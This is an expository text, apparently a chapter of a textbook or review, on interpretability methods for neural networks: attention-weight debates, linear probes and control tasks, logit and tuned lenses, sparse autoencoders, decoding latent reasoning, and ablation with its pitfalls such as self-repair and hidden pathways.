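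An attention weight also doesn't measure the size of a word's contribution. If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a word whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on a word whose value vector has length 5, the first word contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the second contributes one of length 0.5. After the first layer, the vector at each position already includes information from earlier words, so a head that attends to "store" may be picking up something about "John".

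The best-known argument over attention concerned older recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then used a single attention layer to combine the results. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace asked whether the attention weights showed which words had determined the prediction. They compared the weights with other measures of importance, such as how much the output changed when they left out a word, and often found little correlation. For each text, they also searched for a very different set of weights that gave nearly the same prediction, and they frequently found one. They argued that the original weights can't be the reason for a prediction if putting weight on quite different words would have led to the same one.

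This could happen because the layer's output is a weighted average of the words' vectors. If every vector were the same, any weights that add up to one would give the same result. In these networks each word's vector already summarised much of the surrounding text, so the vectors could be partly interchangeable.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to predict like the original but with different attention weights. They also found that on some datasets, a model with equal weights on every word performed about as well as one with learned weights, so those datasets couldn't show whether attention explains predictions.

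The most informative test transferred the attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. Weights from the original models helped this network more than weights from models trained to attend differently. The learned weights therefore contained information about which words mattered, even though other weights could produce similar predictions.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an explanation has to be unique. Jain and Wallace's search for alternatives counts against attention only if uniqueness is required. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that another explanation doesn't make the first one wrong. The two copying routes in the small network raise the same problem, since either is enough to produce the output. Even if several explanations can be valid, researchers have to show that the attention weights matter for the task before interpreting them.

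### Checking a reading on new inputs

Reading a component can establish that it is selective, meaning that it responds more to some inputs than to others, within a stated set of inputs and a stated part of its response range. The label a researcher gives the component is a hypothesis about what the inputs that produce stronger responses have in common, and the researcher can test it on inputs that weren't used to choose the label.

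OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* reports that visualisations of many neurons acting together suggested an image classifier treated noodles as evidence that an image showed a wok rather than a frying pan. The researchers tested this by adding noodles to the corner of an image, which fooled the classifier 45% of the time. This confirmed that noodles affect the answer, but it didn't identify which neurons were responsible.

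Readings can also be useful without being complete. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by reading their top passages, labels and outputs, then used them to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So the readings were informative, but removing a neuron that detects harmful text well may still make little difference to the model's behaviour.

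## Observation: decoding what activations contain

Reading one neuron at a time misses anything a network stores across many neurons. Decoding methods take a whole activation vector and translate it into something a person can check, such as a label, a word, a list of features or a sentence. Most of these methods need a trained translator, so it can be hard to tell how much of a good translation comes from the network and how much from the translator.

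### Linear probes

The simplest decoder is the linear probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activation h at the last word of the Mary-and-John sentence records which name occurs twice. The probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

The term w·h multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in w and adds up the results, b is a constant, and the sigmoid maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The output p is the probe's estimated probability that the repeated name is John. If h = (2, 1), w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the total is 1 and p is about 0.73. The weights w define a direction in activation space, and p depends only on how far h lies along it.

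To train the probe, the researcher runs the network on many labelled sentences and stores the activations, leaving the network's own weights alone. Each label y is 1 for John and 0 for Mary. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average of

−[y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)]

which is close to zero when the probe is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. The researcher then measures accuracy on new sentences. This step is essential, because the residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 numbers at each position. With that many weights to adjust, a linear probe can almost always fit 500 training sentences perfectly, even if a coin toss decided the labels.

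High accuracy on new sentences can also be misleading. If John is the repeated name in 90% of the sentences, a probe that always outputs "John" is right 90% of the time. If the repeated name always comes first, the probe can succeed by detecting which name comes first. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from raw information about the words.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this last problem. They trained probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Cat", for example, might be tagged as a verb in every sentence. Because the tags are random, the probe can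 succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do about equally well on real parts of speech, but the largest can also memorise nearly everything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the ranking of layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer because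 individual words are easier to identify there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike language because they always give a word the same tag, whereas "love" in real English can be a noun or a verb. It also objects that the best way to solve a control task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity gave the wrong ranking. Its method, which prompts the language model for the tag, scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The control assumes that only the probe can learn random tags, which may not hold when the language model helps with the learning.

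*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This total includes the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorises thousands of arbitrary tags needs a long description, even if it is accurate.

Researchers can design controls to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when patched into another run. Early activations succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes had a higher AUC (the chance of ranking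 a random success above a random failure) than the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which is good evidence that the probes detected more than position.

### Information the network does not need

Even a selective probe can find information irrelevant to the network's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some models on ordinary sentence pairs and others only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help the latter choose an answer.

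Probes were then trained to distinguish past from present tense using each model's activations. For one recurrent model, their accuracy was 82.9% after the model's ordinary training and 82.8% after past-only training, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's training and test sentences used different verbs, so memorising the tense of particular verbs cannot explain these results.

Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the same model started from random vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, again with hardly any difference between the two kinds of training. The sentence task therefore had little effect on the probe's accuracy, but a researcher who saw only the 82.8% might easily have concluded that the model relied on tense.

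Ravichander and colleagues argue that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one, but a linear probe can miss information that is there. Suppose a network stores two numbers that have the same sign when John is repeated and opposite signs when Mary is. No single direction separates the two cases, so a linear probe does no better than chance. A larger probe could learn the rule, but it could also memorise more.

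This trade-off limits what "present in the activations" can mean. Activations can't contain more information about the input text than the text itself does, and if an activation preserves the whole text, a strong enough probe could learn any labelling from it. In practice, a successful probe shows that a simple decoder can easily extract the information, not that the network does so.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

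A lens reads an intermediate layer in the network's own output vocabulary. The logit lens needs neither labels nor training. It takes the residual stream h after some layer and applies the step that normally follows the last layer:

logits = U·norm(h)

Here norm is the final rescaling, and U is the matrix that converts a vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The result is the prediction the network would make if the remaining layers added nothing. A researcher can repeat this after each layer to see where "Mary" starts to score higher than "John".

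The logit lens relies on middle layers storing information in the same form as the last layer. This is plausible in a transformer, because every layer adds to the same running vector, but a layer may also write something that only a later layer uses. Suppose layer 5 adds the same large offset to every vector and layer 9 always removes it. Between those layers, the logit lens would decode the offset as a high score for some irrelevant word.

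The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer:

logits = U·norm(A·h + b)

The researcher trains the matrix A and the vector b so that the probabilities match the network's final prediction as closely as possible. In the example, training would set b to cancel the offset. But because the tuned lens is a trained decoder, it shares the weaknesses of a probe. It is trained to match the final answer, so it can use clues that appear before the network has computed that answer. If most questions about France in its training text have the answer "Paris", the lens may output "Paris" as soon as it detects France, several layers before the network has retrieved the city.

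Both lenses also express everything as single tokens, so neither can directly display information such as "this name has occurred twice". If the readings look like nonsense, the layer may still contain plenty of information in a form that the lens cannot show.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what the researcher has decided to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of features, with no labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

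f = ReLU(E·x + c)

x̂ = D·f + d

The vector f records how active each feature is, the columns of D are the features' directions, and x̂ is the reconstructed activation. Training adjusts E, D, c and d to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σfᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the total activation of all the features. The directions have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making f tiny and the directions long.

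The idea comes from superposition. If only a few of the overlapping features are active on any one input, a dictionary that describes each input with a few directions might recover them. But the objective favors short descriptions, and the shortest description may not match the network's own units.

Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and every text about dogs activates both equally. A dictionary with two separate features has a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2 on such a text. A dictionary with one combined direction reconstructs the activation just as well with a total of √2, or about 1.41. Training penalises total activation, so it favours the combined direction, and the "animal" feature doesn't activate on texts about dogs. Barez and colleagues list this problem, called feature absorption, among the known failures of sparse autoencoders.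 Anyone who trusts the label "animal" would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't treat dogs as animals.

The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. For a single feature with true strength a, the estimate f that minimises (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2. Newer designs avoid this by limiting or penalising the number of active features instead of their total activation.

The features come without names, so researchers usually have a language model label them from the passages that activate them most. Bills and colleagues labeled neurons this way, and feature labels can go wrong in the same ways as neuron labels.

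### Autoencoders against simple probes

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to compare with the dictionary. The true features of synthetic data are known, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a practical test on real models. If the features match concepts that a model represents, they should make it easier to train probes for those concepts, especially when labels are few or unreliable.

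They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and mainly used activations from Gemma-2-9B, a Google model. For each task, they picked the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on those features alone. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including the linear probe described above.

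To keep the comparison fair, they imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and is judged on separate test data. They then checked whether adding the autoencoder probe to the options improved the test results. With plenty of training data, the practitioner chose the autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding it didn't meaningfully improve performance with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. When the training labels contained errors, the autoencoder probe did no better than an ordinary linear probe in a direct comparison. On eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example by being in another language, the linear probe generally did better.

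Feature labels did help explain some of these failures. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the probe used eight features, including one labeled "mentions of living rooms" and another labeled "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". A language model ranked the eight by relevance from their labels, and keeping only the top one raised the AUC by 0.024. The same procedure raised it by 0.052 on a second task, but a third seemed to need all eight features.

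Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training examples. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni and Engels report in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they repeatedly found apparent advantages for autoencoders, which disappeared when they compared them with a strong enough simple method.

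These results are strong evidence against using autoencoders to detect known concepts, but weaker evidence against using them to discover unknown ones, because autoencoders are trained without the labelled examples that probes need. A probe would have found the missing curve detectors in InceptionV1 only if somebody had already thought to look for those angles. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out other uses, and they cite earlier work in which features helped to find and remove bias in a classifier. A poor detection score also doesn't show whether a model computes with a feature, since that depends on what information later layers use.

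### Features that change between training runs

If an autoencoder recovered the network's own units, two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points should find the same features. Hu and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues (2025) for the conclusion that the features are not a unique way to divide up a model's activity.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared training runs across several models, layers, dictionary sizes and types of autoencoder. The features that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features each had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

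Together, though, the unstable features tended to occupy the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. For example, one run might describe a plane with directions at 0 and 90 degrees, and another with directions at 45 and 135. Both pairs span the plane, but they have no direction in common. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a synthetic model, where the autoencoders could recover the right subspace without settling on the individual features. For unstable features, a claim about the subspace is therefore safer than a claim about any single direction.

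### Descriptions in words

Some recent tools use a language model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Barez and colleagues cover two, Patchscopes and LatentQA. With Patchscopes, the researcher writes a prompt that asks the model to explain a placeholder word, replaces the activation at that word with the one being studied, and lets the model continue the text. LatentQA trains a language model on activations paired with questions and answers. A researcher can then give the trained model a new activation and ask, for instance, what the text was about or how the model under study is going to reply.

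This is more flexible than a probe, because the researcher can ask about almost anything without training a new classifier. But language models write fluently whether or not they are right. An activation from the Mary-and-John sentence might yield "one friend is handing another a drink", which sounds specific, but a model that had decoded only "store" and "drink" from the activation could have guessed it.

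The basic check is to ask questions with known answers about texts not used in training. The researcher should also put the same questions to a second model that sees the text but not the activation. If it does as well, the descriptions may owe more to inference from the text than to the activation. A description is more convincing if it correctly identifies something the text gives no sign of, such as a habit that researchers have trained into the model. Researchers can also try to predict the activation from the description, much as Bills and colleagues did with neurons.

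### Readable thoughts put to the test

Latent reasoning models show that what researchers can decode from a model's activations can differ greatly from what the model uses. These models feed their internal vectors back in as the next inputs for a few steps before answering, whereas ordinary reasoning models write their intermediate steps as text. With no text to read, researchers decoded the vectors, or "latent thoughts". On arithmetic problems, the logit lens showed intermediate results, which looked like a scratchpad. On puzzles about following links through a graph, the probabilities seemed to spread over several routes and then narrow to the right one, like a search.

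In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested both interpretations with versions of GPT-2 small that they trained separately for each task. Two of them, Coconut and CODI, are latent reasoning models. A control called pause-as-thought uses the same training schedule and extra positions as Coconut, but fills those positions with fixed, learned tokens instead of feeding a vector back.

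The control produced the search pattern too. In Coconut, the top-ranked candidate was correct in 64% of the graph puzzles before the first thought and 93% after the fourth, compared with 65% and 97% in the control. Coconut didn't need its thoughts for these puzzles either, since removing them at test time only lowered its accuracy from 98.0% to 97.8%.

The arithmetic results were more varied. In the table below, "readable" is the share of thoughts in which the logit lens showed an intermediate result from the worked solution. The second row shows a version of Coconut whose training stages were partly mixed up.

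| Model | Readable | Accuracy | Accuracy without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 42.1% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | about 25% |
| Pause-as-thought | 62.1% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

The control had the most readable latent thoughts, but removing them lowered its score by only 5 points. The two versions of Coconut had about equally readable thoughts, but removing them lowered the first version's score by 28 points and raised the second's by 8. The second version may have improved because its mixed stages continued to train it with fewer latent thoughts and more written reasoning.

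Coconut's arithmetic thoughts also passed a stricter test, in which Aswal and colleagues ran the model on one problem while inserting all its thoughts from another. This moved its output about 69% of the way to the output for the other problem, so the answer depended on information in the thoughts.

When Aswal and colleagues repeated the work with a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens found intermediate results in 30.2% of positions in CODI and 30.7% in the base model, which had no training in latent reasoning. Yet CODI's accuracy fell from 44.6% to 23.5% without its thoughts. The accuracy of the pause-as-thought control, which had barely needed its extra positions in GPT-2, fell from 26.8% to 3.9% without them. Aswal and colleagues also cite a case in which a related readout, the Jacobian lens, suggested a strategy that interventions did not support.

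Decoding showed that intermediate results were available in many of these models, but it could not show which models used them. Removing the thoughts did not always answer that question either. Coconut solved the graph puzzles just as well without its thoughts, yet strongly amplifying certain directions within them changed its answers more often than amplifying random directions did. The thoughts could therefore influence the answer even though the model had another way to reach it.

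## Ablation: removing parts of the network

When Aswal and colleagues removed the latent thoughts from their reasoning models, they were performing an ablation. Researchers do the same to neurons, attention heads, directions and whole layers. The ablation effect is the change in performance when they replace the component's activation and let every later part recompute from the new value:

effect = average loss with the component replaced − average loss of the intact network

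Researchers usually report an ablation's effect on the logit difference as the size of the drop, so a fall from 3.56 to 2 is an effect of 1.56. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) measures the loss against the intact network's own predictions instead of the correct answers, so an ablation that corrects one of the network's mistakes still counts as damage. This makes sense if the aim is to explain what the network does, including its mistakes.

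### Choosing a replacement

Later layers use whatever value stands in a removed component's place, so a researcher has to choose a replacement for the component's output. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It can delete information about the current input that later layers would have used. It can also add misleading information, which they call spoofing, either by resembling the activation for a different input or by conflicting with information elsewhere in the network. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the network depended on the component's information, and the common replacements differ in how much spoofing they add.

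| Replacement | Value inserted | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 for every number | What happens if the component writes nothing? |
| Mean | Its average over a set of inputs | What happens if it writes its usual output, with nothing specific to this input? |
| Resample | Its activation on another input, chosen at random | What happens if it responds to the wrong text? |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest average loss | How well can the rest of the network do without information from it? |

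Setting a component's output to zero often removes more than the information it carries. If a head's output always stays close to (5, 5) and small variations around that point carry the information, zeroing also removes the large constant part. Arora points out in *The Hittite problem* that a network may represent "no information" by a vector other than zero. Replacing the output with its mean preserves the constant part, but the mean can be a value that the component never takes, like the 0.5 in the small network. Resampling inserts a real value from another text, so the result depends on the text chosen, and researchers have to average over many texts.

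Because no formula gives the constant for optimal ablation, Li and Janson, who introduced the method, start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, much as in training, but keep the network's weights fixed. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows up to 1,000 steps for each component and stops early if the loss on separate validation data no longer improves.

The small network with y = min(1, h1 + h2) shows the benefit of this. Replacing both h1 and h2 with zeros always makes the output 0, and replacing them with their averages always makes it 1. Either way, the output is wrong by 1 on half of the inputs, so the average squared error is 0.5. Replacing them with constants that add up to 0.5 always makes the output 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 on every input, so the average squared error is only 0.25. All three replacements remove the same information about x1,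 so the extra error from zeros or averages comes from forcing the output to 0 or 1.

Li and Janson prove that the optimal effect is never larger than the effect of zeroing, averaging or resampling. All of these insert a value that does not depend on the current input. No fixed value can give a lower loss than the best fixed value, and neither can a random one, because its average loss is an average over fixed values.

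On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the effect of optimal ablation for the median head or MLP was 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation, 17.7% of the effect of resampling and 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation. So for a typical component, most of the damage measured by the other three methods came from the replacement rather than the lost information. The choice of replacement also changes which components look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking they got by replacing activations with those from sentences with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

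One weakness of optimal ablation is that it fits the constant to the task. If the right answer were usually the same word, the constant could raise that word's logit, which would make the component look less important than it is.

### Self-repair

A small ablation effect shows that the rest of the network can work without the component. It also suggests that the intact network does not use the component, but this does not necessarily follow, because later components may compensate for the removal, which researchers call self-repair.

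In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of each layer in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They measured importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with all other components held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the researchers ablate the layer and let the rest of the model respond. For most layers and prompts, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct effect, although one would expect it to fall by at least that much, and by more if later layers needed the missing output.

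In McGrath and colleagues' examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less once the layer promoting that answer was gone. Together these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. At layer 23, a straight line relating the compensation to the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance.

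Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads in GPT-2 small resulted from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text in several model families. If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average. For the same head, it could range from almost none on one word to so much on another that the ablation raised the right word's logit.

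Some of this repair involves no backup component at all. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. S then falls to a smaller value S′, which amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the right word's logit:

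change = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% rescaling offsets nearly two-fifths of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda give a rough average of 30%, which they describe in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair.

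The size of this effect depends on the replacement. They tested one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the 2% of words where that head contributed most. S fell on 91% of these words with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding S at its original value.

Repair can also come from a later component that partly cancels an earlier one. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the top neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In another model, they found that the repairing neurons mostly differed from prompt to prompt, so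 a researcher could not simply find them once and disable them.

Layers also partly cancel each other in unaltered networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, what each layer added tended to point partly in the opposite direction to what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

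Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input. Doubling the contribution strengthened the opposition. Cancelling it could make the next layer write in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially early in the network. They caution that this second effect may have a separate cause, since cancelling a layer's contribution puts the network in an unusual state. But if layers routinely undo part of each other's contributions, ablating a layer measures only the part of its contribution that the next layer would have left in place.

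Rushing and Nanda think self-repair does limited harm to the search for circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually stand out even after partial repair. Moderately important components are easier to misclassify.

### States that no input produces

Self-repair can make a component look dispensable when the network uses it. An unnatural replacement can cause the opposite mistake by triggering computation that never happens on real inputs. To see how, add a unit to the small network that computes ReLU(h2 − h1), and subtract it from the output:

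y = min(1, h1 + h2) − ReLU(h2 − h1)

Because h1 and h2 are always equal, the new unit is 0 on all four inputs and the network gives the same outputs as before. But setting h1 to 0 when x1 = 1 raises the new unit to 1, which lowers y from 1 to 0. The ablation now makes h1 look necessary, even though h2 still carries the same information.

Grant, Han and colleagues call this a hidden pathway in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Their example misleads in the other direction. They take an activation from class B and add the average difference between classes A and B, which changes the network's decision to A, as intended. For one of the two inputs, however, the change works only through a unit that neither class normally activates, so the experiment appears to succeed without showing how the network recognises class A.

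When an intervention produces unnatural activations, Grant and colleagues call the divergence harmless if it lies only in directions that later layers ignore, because it then can't change the output. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in contexts that the researcher did not test. The label also depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

Adding an average difference, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned part of the activation between inputs all moved activations away from their natural distribution in tests. Those tests did not include zero or mean ablation, but Rushing and Nanda raise the same concern about ablation in general.

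Grant and colleagues' remedy is for interventions that involve training. While learning which part of the activation to swap, they penalise the result for its distance from the average activation on real inputs that already have the intended properties. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without reducing the success rate. On a synthetic task, training with a version of the penalty alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with success rates above 99% in both cases. They stress that a smaller distance reduces the risk of hidden pathways without ruling them out. The remedy doesn't apply to zero or mean ablation, which involve no training. Optimal ablation trains its constant to lower the loss, so the constant need not be close to any natural activation.

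Distance from natural activations may also be a poor warning sign that an intervention is misleading. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers switched them off to find out which interventions had relied on them. Among interventions that produced the intended answer on a pronoun task, distance from the nearest natural activation identified those that relied on a planted pathway with an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the sound ones.

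Liu and Chen instead look at later layers. They repeat the intervention while keeping each later neuron within its range on natural inputs with the same output, and measure how much of the decision disappears. This gave AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed neurons out of their normal range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

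In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did, but Liu and Chen had deliberately kept that test's learned intervention away from the direction that normally carries the information. They studied swaps and shifts, so their results don't show how often ordinary ablation activates hidden pathways.

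### Removing information instead of a component

Ablating a head removes everything it writes. Sometimes the question is about a single property, such as which name is repeated, and many components may carry it. Linear concept erasure removes the property from an activation h by subtracting the part of h that lies along a probe's direction w:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

For the earlier probe, with w = (1, −1) and h = (2, 1), w·h is 1 and w·w is 2, so h′ = (1.5, 1.5) and w·h′ = 0. The projection makes this dot product 0 for any activation, so the probe gives the same output for every sentence.

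Other directions may still carry the property. If sentences that repeat "John" also had larger activations overall, a new probe with weights (1, 1) could detect that. In iterative nullspace projection, which Arora mentions as a way to remove concepts, the researcher repeatedly trains a new probe on the projected activations and removes its direction. Each round removes one more dimension, and enough rounds would damage any network. A fair control is to remove the same number of random directions and compare the damage.

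Amnesic probing tests whether the network relies on a property that a probe can decode, by erasing the property and measuring the change in the network's behaviour. According to Hu and colleagues, Elazar and colleagues' 2021 study found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how important the information is to behaviour. Ranking layers or properties by probe accuracy may therefore give the wrong order of importance.

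Linear erasure can miss some of the information it is meant to remove. If the network stores the repeated name in whether two numbers have the same sign, a linear probe can't detect it and linear erasure leaves it intact for later layers to use. Later layers may also recover an erased property by attending to earlier words. Erasure can also remove other information along with the intended property. If "John" came first in every sentence that repeated it, the same direction might encode both that John was repeated and that John came first, and a loss of performance could be due to losing either. The projection also sets the activation's position along w to 0, though the average position may be a more natural replacement.

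A researcher can also build the projection into the weights of a single component. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, considers a head that turns its internal activation a into an output W·a. If u is a unit vector, replacing W with W(I − uuᵀ) removes the part of the output that depends on a's position along u and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Selective neurons and important neurons

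A neuron that responds only to dogs may not be important for recognising dogs. Hu and colleagues cite Morcos and colleagues (2018), who found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task. They also cite contrary evidence from Bau and colleagues (2020), who found units with a clear meaning and showed that manipulating them changed the network's behaviour.

These findings are compatible, because some selective units can matter even if selectivity is a poor predictor of importance overall. Suppose ten neurons respond only to dogs and the network adds up their outputs. Each is perfectly selective, but removing one loses only a tenth of the evidence. A neuron that responds weakly to many animals could matter more if no other neuron carries its information. Hu and colleagues describe a similar result from the prefrontal cortex, where researchers could still decode the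 details of a task without using the individually selective neurons.

A better test of the dog neurons is to ablate all ten together and compare the effect with that of ablating ten randomly chosen neurons with similar average activity. If ablating the dog neurons harms recognition of dogs much more, but does not harm recognition of other animals any more, the dog neurons matter as a group.

### The logic of lesion studies

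Neuropsychologists face a related problem when they infer what a brain region does from the effects of damage. If damage to region A impairs one task but not another, region A may be specific to the impaired task, or the other task may be easier and survive any moderate damage. Finding a region B with the opposite pattern establishes a double dissociation, which rules out the second explanation because neither task can be the easier one in both cases. An interpretability researcher could look for one head whose ablation harms only the indirect-object task and another whose ablation harms only subject–verb agreement. Even this would not prove that the tasks have separate mechanisms, since both heads could belong to one system that the tasks use in different ways.

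Recovery after damage is harder to interpret. The zebra finches mentioned earlier regained their song after a permanent lesion, while sudden silencing disrupted it at once. Ablating a trained network is more like the silencing, because the weights are fixed and later layers can respond only in ways they have already learned. Some of the damage may come from how those layers react to an unfamiliar state. Removing a component and continuing to train the network would be the closest match to the permanent lesion. If performance recovered, the component would not be essential for the task, but the original network might still have used it.

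Removing two parts together can expose redundancy in a brain, as it did in the small network. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a region found in both hemispheres of the mouse brain, where activity during a delay predicts the animal's next movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay. This suggests that either side can maintain the information and restore it in the other.

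### What a small or large effect permits

Li and Janson's proof implies that if zeroing a head raises the loss by 0.01, the optimal effect is at most 0.01. The researcher then already knows that the rest of the network can do almost as well without the head's information. If zeroing raises the loss by 2, the optimal effect could be anything from 0 to 2.

A null result is therefore good evidence that a component is unnecessary on the inputs tested, with the rest of the network in place, but weak evidence that the intact network doesn't use it. To test whether the network uses it, the researcher should also measure the component's direct effect and ablate it together with possible backups. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) tested single and paired removals on a synthetic network with a known structure. Single removals identified the critical units,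 and paired removals revealed the redundant ones. But the method did not reliably recover synergistic pairs, so testing pairs can miss some interactions.

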